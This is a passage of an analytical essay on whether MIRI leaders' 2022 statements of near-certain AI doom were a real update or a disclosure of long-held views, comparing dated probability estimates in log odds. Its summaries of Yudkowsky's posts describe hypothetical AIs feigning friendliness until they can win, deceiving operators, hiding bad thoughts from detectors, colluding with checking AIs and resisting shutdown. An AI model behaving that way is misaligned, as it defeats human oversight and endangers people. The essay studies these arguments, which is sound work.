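# Did MIRI's 2022 near-certain-doom statements reflect a real update or the disclosure of longstanding views?

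## What MIRI's leaders said in spring 2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from harming humanity. In April and June 2022, its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published two long posts on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place. He treated human extinction from AI as close to certain in both. Readers have since argued over whether the posts reflect a change in what he and his colleagues believed, or only in what they were willing to publish.

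### MIRI and its people

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile of Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, MIRI's research helped establish the field of AI alignment, the study of how to make a powerful AI system pursue what its builders intend.

Three people matter most to the dispute. In 2022, Yudkowsky was a senior research fellow and board member. MIRI's staff page, *Our Team*, describes him as a decision theorist whose work in mathematical logic heavily shaped the organisation's research. Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, was executive director, the most senior post. *MIRI's New Executive Director* (Krakovna 2015) announced that he would take over in May 2015 from Luke Muehlhauser, who was leaving for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Soares was also the main author of most of MIRI's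 technical agenda on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent would reason and decide. Rob Bensinger, who joined in 2013, worked in communications and explained MIRI's research and strategy to outsiders.

Yudkowsky wrote both posts alone. They still bear on MIRI as a whole because his opinion carried unusual weight there. When MIRI rearranged its leadership in 2023, it made him chair of the board to reflect what it described as his existing influence on strategy. In the same announcement, MIRI said that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed enough about which research directions were most promising that the board gave each of them a separate budget. Yudkowsky's statements are therefore good evidence of his own views but weaker evidence of what Soares or the research staff thought.

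### Why they think AGI could kill everyone

The danger they have in mind comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do, and from the even more capable systems they expect to follow it. MIRI sets out the case in a later edition of the June post. It starts from orthogonality, the claim that a highly intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a system kind. Developers would have to give the system a goal that includes human welfare, and MIRI holds that they do not know how. They train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its outputs score well. This shapes the behaviour they can check but leaves the aims behind it unknown. The last step is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. In MIRI's example,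 a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would not hate people, but it could use their atoms, and it would do its task better with more resources, control and intelligence. It would also have reason to seem friendly until it was nearly sure of winning. On this argument, a system far more capable than humans and indifferent to them would have both a motive to remove them and the ability to do so.

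### The Death with Dignity post

The first post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", appeared on 1 April 2022 and closes with an exchange that plays on the date. According to its opening summary, humanity will not solve the alignment problem or try very hard to, and since survival is "unattainable", people should work on helping humanity die with "slightly more dignity".

Yudkowsky writes that his own organisation "didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't", and he gives other researchers no better prospects. He thinks the schemes of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, have no chance of working before the AI laboratory DeepMind destroys the world. Chris Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Yudkowsky thinks this work might at best let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. In his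 scenario, the managers then ask what they should do, and nobody knows how to build a system that would not deceive them. They carry on because the warning is uncertain and rival projects are close behind. More responsible managers would not change the outcome, he writes, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Yudkowsky argues that people lose the motivation to improve their odds of survival when those odds are so low, and he proposes "dignity" as a remedy. He defines it by the log odds of survival, so doubling a tiny chance counts as real progress. He therefore advises people to keep working. When an imagined questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, the answer is "Don't be ridiculous". Yudkowsky allows that he may be wrong about something fundamental in a way that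 makes the problem easier, and thinks that only people who had kept up serious work could take advantage of that. He does not expect this to happen, because when an engineer misunderstands rocketry, the usual result is a rocket that explodes sooner than expected, not one that flies perfectly on half the fuel.

Most of the remaining text is about how to act. Yudkowsky warns against justifying a scheme by saying that everyone is dead anyway if it fails. He says people who reason this way keep making convenient assumptions until they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. He also rejects lying to keep others calm, and he rejects unethical acts meant to save the world because he says they would not save it.

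Two passages in this part seem to support different sides of the later dispute. In one, he writes that he had tried for a while to live by "the dictum of not panicking people", that this had not particularly worked, and that if everyone is going to die he "may as well speak plainly before then". This suggests he had been holding back his opinion. In the other, he recalls fighting hardest when survival still seemed closer to 50%, which suggests his estimate had fallen.

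### The list of lethalities

The second post, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), came out on 5 June. It argues in 43 numbered items that the situation is hopeless, which the April post mostly takes as given. Yudkowsky apologises for the form, explaining that he had failed several times to write a well-organised account and was settling for "a poorly organized list of individual rants".

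Yudkowsky clarifies his claim in three preliminary remarks, numbered −3 to −1. He first takes orthogonality and instrumental convergence as known. He then sets a low bar for success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He doesn't require a proof of safety or a machine that shares human values exactly. Finally, he says the problem is solvable in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The difficulty, he argues, is that they must find those methods in limited time and without the usual freedom to fail and try again.

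In items 1 to 9, Yudkowsky argues that humanity cannot avoid the problem or swap it for an easier one. He says AI will not stop at the human level, citing AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself. As a minimum example of how a superior intelligence might kill everyone, he describes it ordering custom proteins by email and persuading somebody to mix them, producing microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and strike simultaneously. He gives most weight to the need to succeed on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failure, but he argues that nobody would survive the first failure with a sufficiently dangerous system. He adds that it would not help for the leading group to hold back, because two years after one group could destroy the world, five others could too. Somebody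 would therefore have to use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop every other group from building an unaligned one. He illustrates the scale with the destruction of all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, but denies that he advocates it. He argues that a system weak enough to be safe could not carry out an act on that scale.

The technical core runs from item 10 to item 36. It opens with the argument that developers can train a system only where its mistakes are survivable, and must then trust its good behaviour to hold where mistakes are fatal. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, partly because of how human intelligence evolved. Natural selection, the only optimising process that has already produced general intelligence, favoured only reproduction, yet humans ended up with other aims and invented contraception. He also argues that training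 corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but can leave a wrong goal in place, because a system with that goal can still behave perfectly on every test. He reports that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to get itself shut down.

Yudkowsky thinks examining a network from the inside would not solve the problem. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts, he argues, would partly improve its thoughts and partly make the bad ones harder to detect. If developers use one AI to check another, the two may agree to act against human interests. He notes in passing that he had made some of these arguments before.

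The last seven items are about the people working on AI. Yudkowsky does not think the field of AI safety is making real progress. He says its researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He complains that nobody else had written such a list, even though he had been busy with other things for about five years, and that nobody has a plan that survives a first inspection. He writes that worlds that survive do not rely on "one tired guy with health problems" to find lethal problems. MIRI's later edition drops most of this personal material and instead compares AI developers unfavourably with people who build bridges. Most of the earlier items, if true, would be true in any year, but a verdict on the field in 2022 depends on what researchers had achieved by then.

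### The numbers in the posts

Neither post gives an overall probability that AI will kill everyone, or a date by which it will do so. Both give figures about survival or the success of a plan, but the figures measure quite different things.

| Figure | Post | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "from 0% to 0%" | April | Humanity's chance of survival before and after somebody doubles it |
| "more like 0.1% than 0" | April | How likely a desperate alignment scheme might look to succeed, in a better case than the expected one |
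| About 50% | April | Humanity's chance of survival as it seemed at an earlier, undated time |
| About 50% | April | The chance that a scheme works in practice when it looks certain to work even to Yudkowsky |
| 40%, then 0% | April | The apparent and the real chance of success of a less convincing scheme |
| "probability roughly 1" | June | The chance that an AGI kills everyone, if developers build it with existing techniques |
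| Under 50% | June | A risk of killing more than a billion people that Yudkowsky would accept |
| Under 5% | June | The risk he thinks developers could reach with slightly more effort, once they had escaped near-certain death |

The phrase "from 0% to 0%" is a joke about rounding. The chance must be above zero but too small to show, because doubling zero changes nothing and a chance of exactly zero has no finite log odds. Nothing in the post suggests that Yudkowsky meant readers to calculate a limit from it, though rounding to whole percentages would put the starting chance below 0.25%. He offers the 0.1% figure as an improvement on what he expects, which implies that he thought the actual prospects were worse. But the figure describes how a single scheme might look to well-informed people, and he does not present it as humanity's chance of survival.

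The phrase "probability roughly 1" is the closest the June post comes to an estimate, though the sentence containing it is awkward. Yudkowsky is describing a very modest request, that an AGI not be almost sure to kill everyone, and he says existing techniques are not on course to meet even that. The statement is conditional on somebody building a powerful AGI with those techniques. He also argues that abstaining from building one only buys time, which brings his position close to an unconditional forecast, but he never gives that forecast as a number. The 50% and 5% in the same passage illustrate how little he is asking for and are not forecasts.

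Readers have supplied their own wording and figures for Yudkowsky's view. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a reader's digest of the June post, describes him as calling it "unlikely" that anyone survives, which is milder than the original. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay prompted by the April post, paraphrases that post as saying everyone is "virtually certain to die soon". The philosopher Émile P. Torres says Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95%, a figure that appears in neither post.

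"Near-certain doom" is a fair summary of a text in which survival is "unattainable" and death has a probability of "roughly 1", but the phrase is imprecise. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival and someone who gives it 0.1% could both accept it, though the first chance is fifty times the second. Any comparison between the posts and earlier statements is therefore a comparison with a range of probabilities.

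### The two accounts

According to the first account, the posts reflect a real update because Yudkowsky, and perhaps Soares, had given humanity a substantially better chance in earlier years and lowered the estimate sharply not long before 2022. According to the second, which Bensinger and others at MIRI have put forward, the leaders had been very pessimistic for years, and the change in 2022 was mainly that Yudkowsky said so more openly and bluntly.

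## How to tell a changed estimate from a newly disclosed one

Both accounts can be true, because a person can lower an estimate over many years and then publish it all at once. Telling a changed estimate from a newly disclosed one requires separating what Yudkowsky and his colleagues believed at each date from what they told others.

### Update, disclosure and tone

An update is a change in a person's own probability, whether or not anyone else hears of it. A disclosure is the publication of a probability the person already held. A change of tone is a blunter expression of a view whose probability hasn't changed. Disclosure and a change of tone differ in whether readers could already have known the probability. If a scientist wrote in 2018 that humanity had a 3% chance of survival, and with the same estimate writes in 2022 that everyone is going to die, only the tone is new. If she had kept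 the 3% to herself, the 2022 text is a disclosure.

All three can happen together. Suppose a researcher puts humanity's chance of survival at 30% in 2015, 15% in 2018, 7% in 2020 and 3% in 2022. Her only public statements are a mild talk in 2015 and a blunt essay in 2022. Readers who know only these think she suddenly lost hope. Colleagues who talked with her every week remember her estimate falling gradually, and they are right that she was very pessimistic well before the essay.

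The update account requires a large fall in Yudkowsky's or Soares's estimate of humanity's chances not long before 2022. Showing that either of them updated at some point isn't enough, because almost anyone who thinks about a question for twenty years will change their mind somewhat. A large fall that had ended by 2016, for example, would be a real change of mind, but it would fit the disclosure account.

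### Measuring the size of a fall

Percentage points are a poor measure of such changes. A fall from 50% to 45% and a fall from 6% to 1% are both five points, yet the first leaves most of the hope intact and the second removes five sixths of it. Log odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. The base-2 logarithm of the odds then gives a number of bits:

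log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% is 0 bits and 80% is 2 bits. Each further bit doubles the odds, and each bit lost halves them.

Bits also measure the strength of evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page on a website of mathematical explanations, describes somebody who starts at 50% and makes five independent observations, each twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. These steps get smaller, but each is exactly one bit in log odds because the observations are equally strong. Small probabilities can therefore be very far apart in log odds. Arbital gives the distance between one in a hundred and one in a million as about 13.3 bits, and between 11% and 10% as only 0.15. No amount of evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

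The Death with Dignity post measures progress in log odds because Yudkowsky thinks humanity is near the bottom of the scale. Probability plotted against log odds forms an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, which he calls the logistic success curve. An effort worth one bit raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 0.1% chance only to about 0.2%. The two gains are equal in bits, but the second is tiny in percentage points. Expected lives saved still depend on percentage points, which Yudkowsky acknowledges when he writes that the times when the curve is steeper matter more.

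Yudkowsky had already used the same scheme in November 2017, in MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, an investor asks a computer security expert to help a company that is building trading drones under a careless boss. The expert puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might multiply the odds of success by five, which would bring the odds against down to 200,000 to 1. In percentages, that is a move from "0.0% to 0.0%". The same advice would lift a company with a 15% chance to about 47%. So the joke about doubling a chance "from 0% to 0%" was not new in April 2022. But the drone company is fictional, so the dialogue is evidence of how Yudkowsky thought about long odds in 2017, not of what odds he gave humanity.

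Yudkowsky gave no overall figure in 2022, so this calculation uses 1% for "near 0%", which is log₂(1/99), or about −6.6 bits. If he had previously put survival at 50% (0 bits), his estimate fell by 6.6 bits. If he had previously put it at 5% (about −4.2 bits), it fell by only 2.4 bits. The table gives the results for other starting points and for an end point of 0.1%.

| Earlier survival probability | Fall to 1%, in percentage points | Fall to 1%, in bits | Fall to 0.1%, in bits |
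|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 19 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 2% | 1 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

For a given end point, the size of the change depends entirely on the baseline. The end point is uncertain too, and choosing 0.1% adds about 3.3 bits to every row, so it is impossible to say exactly how far anyone's estimate fell. The gap between rows stays the same, though. A person who started at 50% moved 4.2 bits further than one who started at 5%, if both reached the same end point.

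The bits also measure how much bad news would justify the change. A consistent reasoner whose estimate of the chance of survival falls from 50% to 1% needs evidence that is 99 times as likely in a doomed world as in one that survives. A reasoner who starts at 5% needs evidence that is only about five times as likely. A few disappointing years could plausibly supply the smaller amount. The larger amount would take a much more dramatic event, a long series of setbacks, or the discovery that an argument for hope had been wrong from the start.

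### What each account leads one to expect

An obvious baseline is the chance of survival that MIRI's leaders publicly gave humanity before 2022. If they changed their minds, their estimates from a few years earlier should be much higher than in 2022. If they were disclosing longstanding views, any candid estimates from those years should already be low, and where they were holding back, they should have been vague or given no estimate. A very low estimate from long before 2022 is strong evidence for disclosure. A moderate one supports an update unless there is independent reason to think the speaker softened it. The reason has to be independent because otherwise a defender of the disclosure account could explain away every hopeful thing that MIRI's leaders wrote.

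Private estimates are better evidence than public ones because people have fewer reasons to soften them. They may be preserved in letters, anonymous survey answers or colleagues' memories. If MIRI's leaders updated late, the odds of survival they gave in private and in public should have fallen at about the same time. If they were disclosing an old view, their private odds should have been low for years while their public odds were higher or unstated.

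An organisation's decisions can reveal a loss of hope before anyone writes about it, since people tend to stop funding plans they no longer believe in. In a later strategy update, MIRI quotes Soares's verdict from December 2020 that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it. Soares published this sixteen months before the Death with Dignity post, so at least some of the pessimism was already public by April 2022. This gives only limited support to the disclosure account, because the verdict is about one research programme, not humanity's survival. MIRI also presumably had some hope for the programme when it began, which suggests that its leaders became more pessimistic between 2017 and 2020.

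The reasons people give also matter. Somebody who has recently updated should be able to name events that surprised them and explain why, while somebody disclosing an old view has to explain why they are speaking now. The two are easy to confuse because a writer may cite last month's news to illustrate an argument from 2008. Citing the news indicates an update only if the writer thinks it changed their estimate.

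Figures from after 2022 are the least useful. If a low estimate stayed stable after 2022, that does not show that the view was old, because a person could have changed their mind in 2021 and not since. This holds even though an estimate based on general arguments should be more stable than one based on recent events, which later events might move again.

### Rules for comparing dated statements

Two statements can look like evidence of a change when the speaker's opinion has hardly moved. A common cause is that readers mistake a lower bound for an estimate. For example, a campaigner trying to persuade sceptics in 2016 that AI risk deserves funding might write that the chance of extinction is at least 10%, which is all her argument needs, though her own estimate is 80%. If she publishes an estimate of 85% in 2022, a reader who took the 10% as her earlier estimate will conclude that her probability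 of human survival fell from 90% to 15%, or by 5.7 bits. It actually fell from 20% to 15%, or by half a bit.

People can just as easily leave out the conditions on an estimate. For example, an economist might think there is a 50% chance that somebody builds AGI by 2060, and a 60% chance that it quickly kills everyone if they do. In one interview he gives the overall risk of extinction from AGI by 2060, which is 30%. Years later, he gives the risk if somebody builds AGI, which is 60%. If a newspaper prints both numbers without the conditions, his estimate will seem to have doubled even though it hasn't changed.

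Figures may also describe different events. Suppose an engineer gives developers a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards, but thinks people would survive one time in four even if the safeguards were insufficient, because the systems might turn out less dangerous than she fears. Her survival probability is then about 29% rather than 5%. Similarly, a philosopher might see a 70% chance that humanity loses most of the value of its future but only a 40% chance of extinction, because he includes in the 70% a permanent dictatorship in which billions of people are still alive. Comparing his 70% with somebody else's estimate of extinction would make him look much gloomier than he is.

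Readers also attribute one person's figure to a whole organisation. Suppose the founder of an institute puts the risk at 95% and most of her researchers put it at about 40%. A reporter quotes the founder one year and a researcher the next, and concludes that the institute's estimate has fallen, although nobody there has changed their mind. The same mistake is easy to make with Yudkowsky and MIRI.

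Finally, refusing to give an estimate does not show that someone held a moderate view. If a physicist declines to give a number in 2016 and says 99% in 2022, their 2016 estimate could have been 20% or 99%. A reader who assumes it was 99%, or whatever seemed reasonable at the time, has invented the baseline.

Two figures are therefore directly comparable only if the same person gave both as actual estimates of the same event, under the same conditions and over the same period. Readers can sometimes convert one kind of figure into another, as with the economist's 30% and 60%, but only with a further number from the same person. In the engineer's case, the result depends on her view that people would have a one in four chance of surviving without good safeguards. If she put that chance at one in twenty, her overall survival probability would be about 10%.

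### Why people withhold high estimates

The disclosure account assumes that MIRI's leaders had some reason to keep quiet or speak mildly, and several are plausible. They might have feared causing panic, which could lead to hasty laws or make governments race to build the technology first. Fear of panic is the motive Yudkowsky mentions in the April post. They might also have feared seeming odd, since a researcher who says that everybody will probably die sounds less sober than one who calls the risk small but worth attention, even if the first has thought about it more carefully. Or they might have worried that pessimism would be self-fulfilling, because talented people will not join an effort that its own leaders call hopeless.

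These motives would leave different evidence. A person who fears public panic can still be frank with colleagues, and one who fears ridicule can be frank in an anonymous survey. Someone who worries about discouraging staff may hide the estimate from them too, in which case even private records will be misleading. People can also have incentives to overstate the risk. An alarming number attracts attention, and it may also attract donations to a charity that exists to prevent a catastrophe. We therefore can't assume that people's true estimates are always worse than their public ones.

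Withholding an estimate is hard to prove afterwards, because the public record looks the same as if there had been nothing to withhold. The people who could settle the matter are usually the ones whose account is in question. Claiming to have seen the danger early may benefit them, but it may also embarrass them, since donors can ask why they weren't told. Even an honest person may misremember. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a critic claimed that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky had still thought symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, was a more likely route to AGI than deep learning, the training of large neural networks. When another reader quoted a 2008 post that seemed to contradict this, the critic stood by the claim. In January 2026, after finding the old Facebook exchanges, the critic added a correction admitting to having misremembered important details. The dispute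 wasn't about survival probabilities, but a colleague trying to recall Yudkowsky's views on those from ten years earlier could make the same kind of mistake.

The best evidence of withholding is a low estimate of the chance of survival that somebody wrote down at the time but did not publish. It is also useful if the speaker said at the time that they preferred not to give a number, although this shows only that they had something to withhold, not how low their estimate was. Later testimony carries more weight when several people give it independently, or when it includes details that are inconvenient for the speaker, such as a period of greater optimism.

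## Public figures and statements up to 2020

MIRI's leaders published few numerical estimates of humanity's chances before 2021. They gave most of these in passing, in e-mails and blog comments, and nearly all concern something narrower than overall survival.

### Nanotechnology as the danger, 1999–2000

At 19, Yudkowsky was already predicting the end of the world, but he expected nanotechnology to cause it. He used the word to mean building things atom by atom. He feared weapons made this way and "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. On 5 January 1999 he posted *Re: Major Technologies* to the Extropians list, an e-mail forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life. Yudkowsky (1999) argued that military nanotechnology would defeat any defence, that countries could develop it with less warning than nuclear weapons, and that it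 would reward whoever struck first. He expected deterrence to fail and thought threatened nuclear powers might attack early. "So the world will blow up", he concluded. He thought humanity's main hope of survival was to build AI quickly.

In March Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". His original message is known through a reply that quotes it, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, by another member of the list, den Otter (1999). Yudkowsky's most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, and he expected "nanowar" before 2015, so the AI would probably come too late to rescue humanity. Of all his statements up to 2020, the 30% figure comes closest to an overall survival probability, though he gives it as an upper limit. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns it into a forecast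 of at least a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology. The 70% follows from his figure, but his sentence covers every way humanity might fail, even if the dates beside it leave little doubt that nanotechnology worried him most.

In the same reply, den Otter objected that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated the threat from superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky (1999) answered a few hours later in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. If he had to choose between goo and a "Power", his word for a superintelligence, he would take his chances "on the benevolence of the Power", because the goo was certain to eat people and the Power might not. He concluded that people would do best to build AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile, which is nearly the opposite of what he argued in 2022.

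In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institute to bring about the Singularity, which he defined as the technological creation of an intelligence smarter than humans. He named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and AI as the best way to get past that threat. He wanted the AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he thought there was about an even chance of nanotechnology by 2010. An appendix uses probabilities of 30% for "nanowar" and 50% for the Singularity to illustrate how to compare two courses of action. These figures shouldn't be read as survival odds, and Yudkowsky adds that he has never done such a calculation himself.

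MIRI began work in July 2000 with the same confidence in AI. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an introduction that was on the institute's website that October. In it, the institute answers "Yes" when asked whether superhuman minds will be friendly to humanity, at least if they follow its design. It adds that it would not exist if it believed otherwise.

These forecasts show that Yudkowsky was willing to predict catastrophe long before 2022. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* treats the nanotechnology forecast as a close parallel to his later view of AI, since both give an unusually high probability of near-term doom. That parallel bears on how far to trust him, not on when he came to expect doom from AI. The early messages show that he was counting on AI to save everyone until about 2000, so his pessimism about AI cannot be older than that.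 The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He later told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". The 30% figure therefore cannot serve as a baseline for his views on AI.

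The plan is more useful as evidence about what Yudkowsky was willing to withhold. He ranked audiences by how much "future shock" they could bear, and advised supporters to leave the most startling ideas out of articles for newcomers and let interested readers find the full account online. He thought toning the message down for fear of panic might be right for introductory pages, but saw no point in doing it on the advanced ones. He also ruled out lying, and said that readers who went on to the full account should not feel that the introduction had deceived them.

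So Yudkowsky had a worked-out theory of how bluntly to speak more than twenty years before he wrote about "the dictum of not panicking people". This makes it more plausible that he later held something back. But he was then trying to win support for building a superintelligence, and the material he wanted to save for experienced readers was mostly about how drastically it would change the world. The plan contains no sign that he was keeping a survival estimate to himself, and he published one in 1999.

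### AI becomes the danger, 2005–2011

By the mid-2000s Yudkowsky was writing about AI as a danger in its own right. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he worked on two chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2005, three years before it came out. In the chapter on AI, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he warns that people conclude too early that they understand AI. He still thought a well-designed AI could protect humanity from other dangers, but he no longer expected an AI to behave well just because it was intelligent.

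In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on how suddenly AI would surpass humans. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* recounts that he pictured a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement" finding a few deep insights and writing a program able to improve its own code, after which an intelligence explosion would follow. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

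The debate was not directly about survival, but about speed, which affects the odds of survival. If a system can go from harmless to unstoppable within days, nobody has time to correct a mistake in its goals. Someone who expects this will think an unaligned AGI would almost certainly be fatal, but can still be hopeful about humanity's chances if they expect somebody to get the goals right beforehand.

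*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* also complains that his public writing up to the early 2010s presented the case for AI risk as tight and decisive, although he later recalled that in those years he had put the chance of doom at around 50%. If his recollection is accurate, readers could not have inferred that probability from how confidently he wrote. Someone can be certain that a danger is real and that most people are wrong to dismiss it, and still think humanity has an even chance of escaping it.

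The most frequently quoted number from this period comes from a 2011 discussion under an interview with Yudkowsky on the mathematical physicist John Baez's blog. In that discussion, which the science-fiction writer Greg Egan joined, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not think the odds of "badly done AI" wiping people out were small, and that "they're easily larger than 10%". Taken alone, this might suggest an estimate of perhaps 15% or 20%, which would make his later position a huge change.

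The rest of the comment rules out that reading. Yudkowsky was discussing whether AI was a sensible use of limited money and effort. He said that if somebody could show that the probability was under 1%, he and his colleagues would drop AI until they had dealt with more realistic dangers, such as nanotechnology. He needed only a risk comfortably above 1% for this argument. The 10% is a floor, and "easily" suggests that he thought the real figure was well above it. Readers can conclude from the remark only that he put humanity's chance of getting past this danger below 90%, which is consistent with an estimate of either 50% or 1%.

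Yudkowsky also gave no date for it when Baez asked him about timescales. He replied that he had no logical way of knowing the answer and was reluctant to make one up. He thought it was much harder to say when an intelligence explosion would happen than whether it would.

### Soares and Muehlhauser, 2014–2015

The lowest figure came from Soares. In 2014, the year before he became executive director, the *Financial Times* reported his view that there was "only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI". The newspaper was paraphrasing, so Soares may have put it differently or attached conditions that the reporter left out.

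The 5% figure is the chance that developers succeed at a technical task, so his survival probability may have been higher. If he gave people a one in ten chance of surviving if safeguards were inadequate, his survival probability was about 15%. A fall from 15% to 1% is about 4 bits, whereas a fall from 5% to 1% is 2.4 bits.

In 2014, eight years before the Death with Dignity post, Soares, a leading MIRI researcher, told a major newspaper that the central problem would probably go unsolved. This is strong evidence that such pessimism was not new at MIRI in 2022. But Soares did not hold this view continuously, as he became more hopeful for a time after 2014.

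Muehlhauser gave a more moderate picture in 2015, near the end of his time as executive director. Replying to a popular essay on superintelligence by the blogger Tim Urban, he wrote that the people Urban described were often more pessimistic than the essay suggested. He said many of them were roughly "65%-85% confident that machine superintelligence will lead to human extinction" and thought humanity would rise to the challenge in only a small minority of possible worlds.

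This range implies that they gave humanity at most a 15% to 35% chance if somebody built a superintelligence. Muehlhauser refers only to extinction, not to comparable losses, so their full probability of doom may have been higher. He also doesn't name anybody or place himself within the range. Yudkowsky could have been one of the many, or more pessimistic than any of them. The statement is better evidence of opinion in the circles around MIRI than of any individual's view. People there openly said that extinction was more likely than not, but they typically gave humanity a real chance.

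### Two exchanges with Bryan Caplan, 2016–2017

The economist Bryan Caplan prompted two statements from Yudkowsky on the blog EconLog. In March 2016 Yudkowsky challenged him to say which of four claims he denied: orthogonality, instrumental convergence, the possibility that AI would gain capability very rapidly, and the conclusion that unfriendly AI was therefore a critical problem. Caplan (2016) accepted that AIs are not automatically nice and agreed with instrumental convergence, but rejected the last two claims. He also complained that Yudkowsky had written of a "possibility" of rapid gain instead of giving an unconditional probability with a time frame.

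Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that only probabilities matter, but he still declined to name a year for AGI because, he said, neither he nor anyone else had good knowledge of it. He said his behaviour suggested he was planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years. He added that he would be "pretty shocked" if an AGI could match humans at everything a one-hour conversation can examine and "life as we know it" was still going on two years later. He would even be "pretty shocked" if AI reached that point before the end of the world, because he thought a machine would need to be strictly superhuman to pass as human.

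The remark is strong evidence that Yudkowsky expected a fast and total transformation, but weaker evidence that he expected a fatal one, and he gave no number for either. The phrase "end of the world" suggests near-certain doom, but he introduced the test as an answer about how long AI would take to move from human level to far beyond it. A friendly superintelligence would also end life as we know it, perhaps within months, by curing diseases and making work unnecessary. Somebody who gave humanity good odds could therefore be just as shocked to see ordinary life continue.

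The second statement was a bet, whose terms Caplan (2017) set out in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky would pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking around on Earth's surface, or if somebody deliberately destroys the world with an AGI under their control. He does not win if people are gone because somebody built an AGI and let it loose, which Yudkowsky said "would not surprise me".

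It is tempting to read a probability off the stakes. Yudkowsky can invest the $100 for thirteen years at a real interest rate r, and he owes $200 only if the world survives. If p is his probability that AI ends the world before 2030, he breaks even when:

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − p)

With no interest, p is 50%. It falls to 35% at a real interest rate of 2% a year, and to zero at about 5.5%. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. Someone who could not borrow more cheaply elsewhere might accept these terms even if they thought the world was perfectly safe.

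Yudkowsky gave another reason for not taking the implied figure seriously. In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won every bet he made, so Yudkowsky asked to bet against him on the end of the world to exploit Caplan's luck and his own lack of it. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but added that readers might infer something from his first instinct, that the world lasting until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. This suggests that he feared AGI might arrive soon. It isn't an estimate of the chance of survival, and even a literal reading would cover only the years to 2030.

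A reader commenting on the same post described an older and more revealing bet. In 2008 the reader paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created a nonaligned superintelligence and the world was not destroyed. Ignoring interest, he would break even if he put the chance of both happening at 1%. If he thought there was a 50% chance that somebody would build such a machine, the terms imply that he gave humanity at most about a 2% chance of surviving it.

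The stakes were trivial, the reader used a pseudonym, and Yudkowsky may have accepted mainly to make a point. Even so, the bet fits his arguments of the time. Survival would depend on whether developers succeeded in aligning the machine, but the bet doesn't address that question, and nobody would owe anything if they did succeed.

### Strategy and timing in 2017

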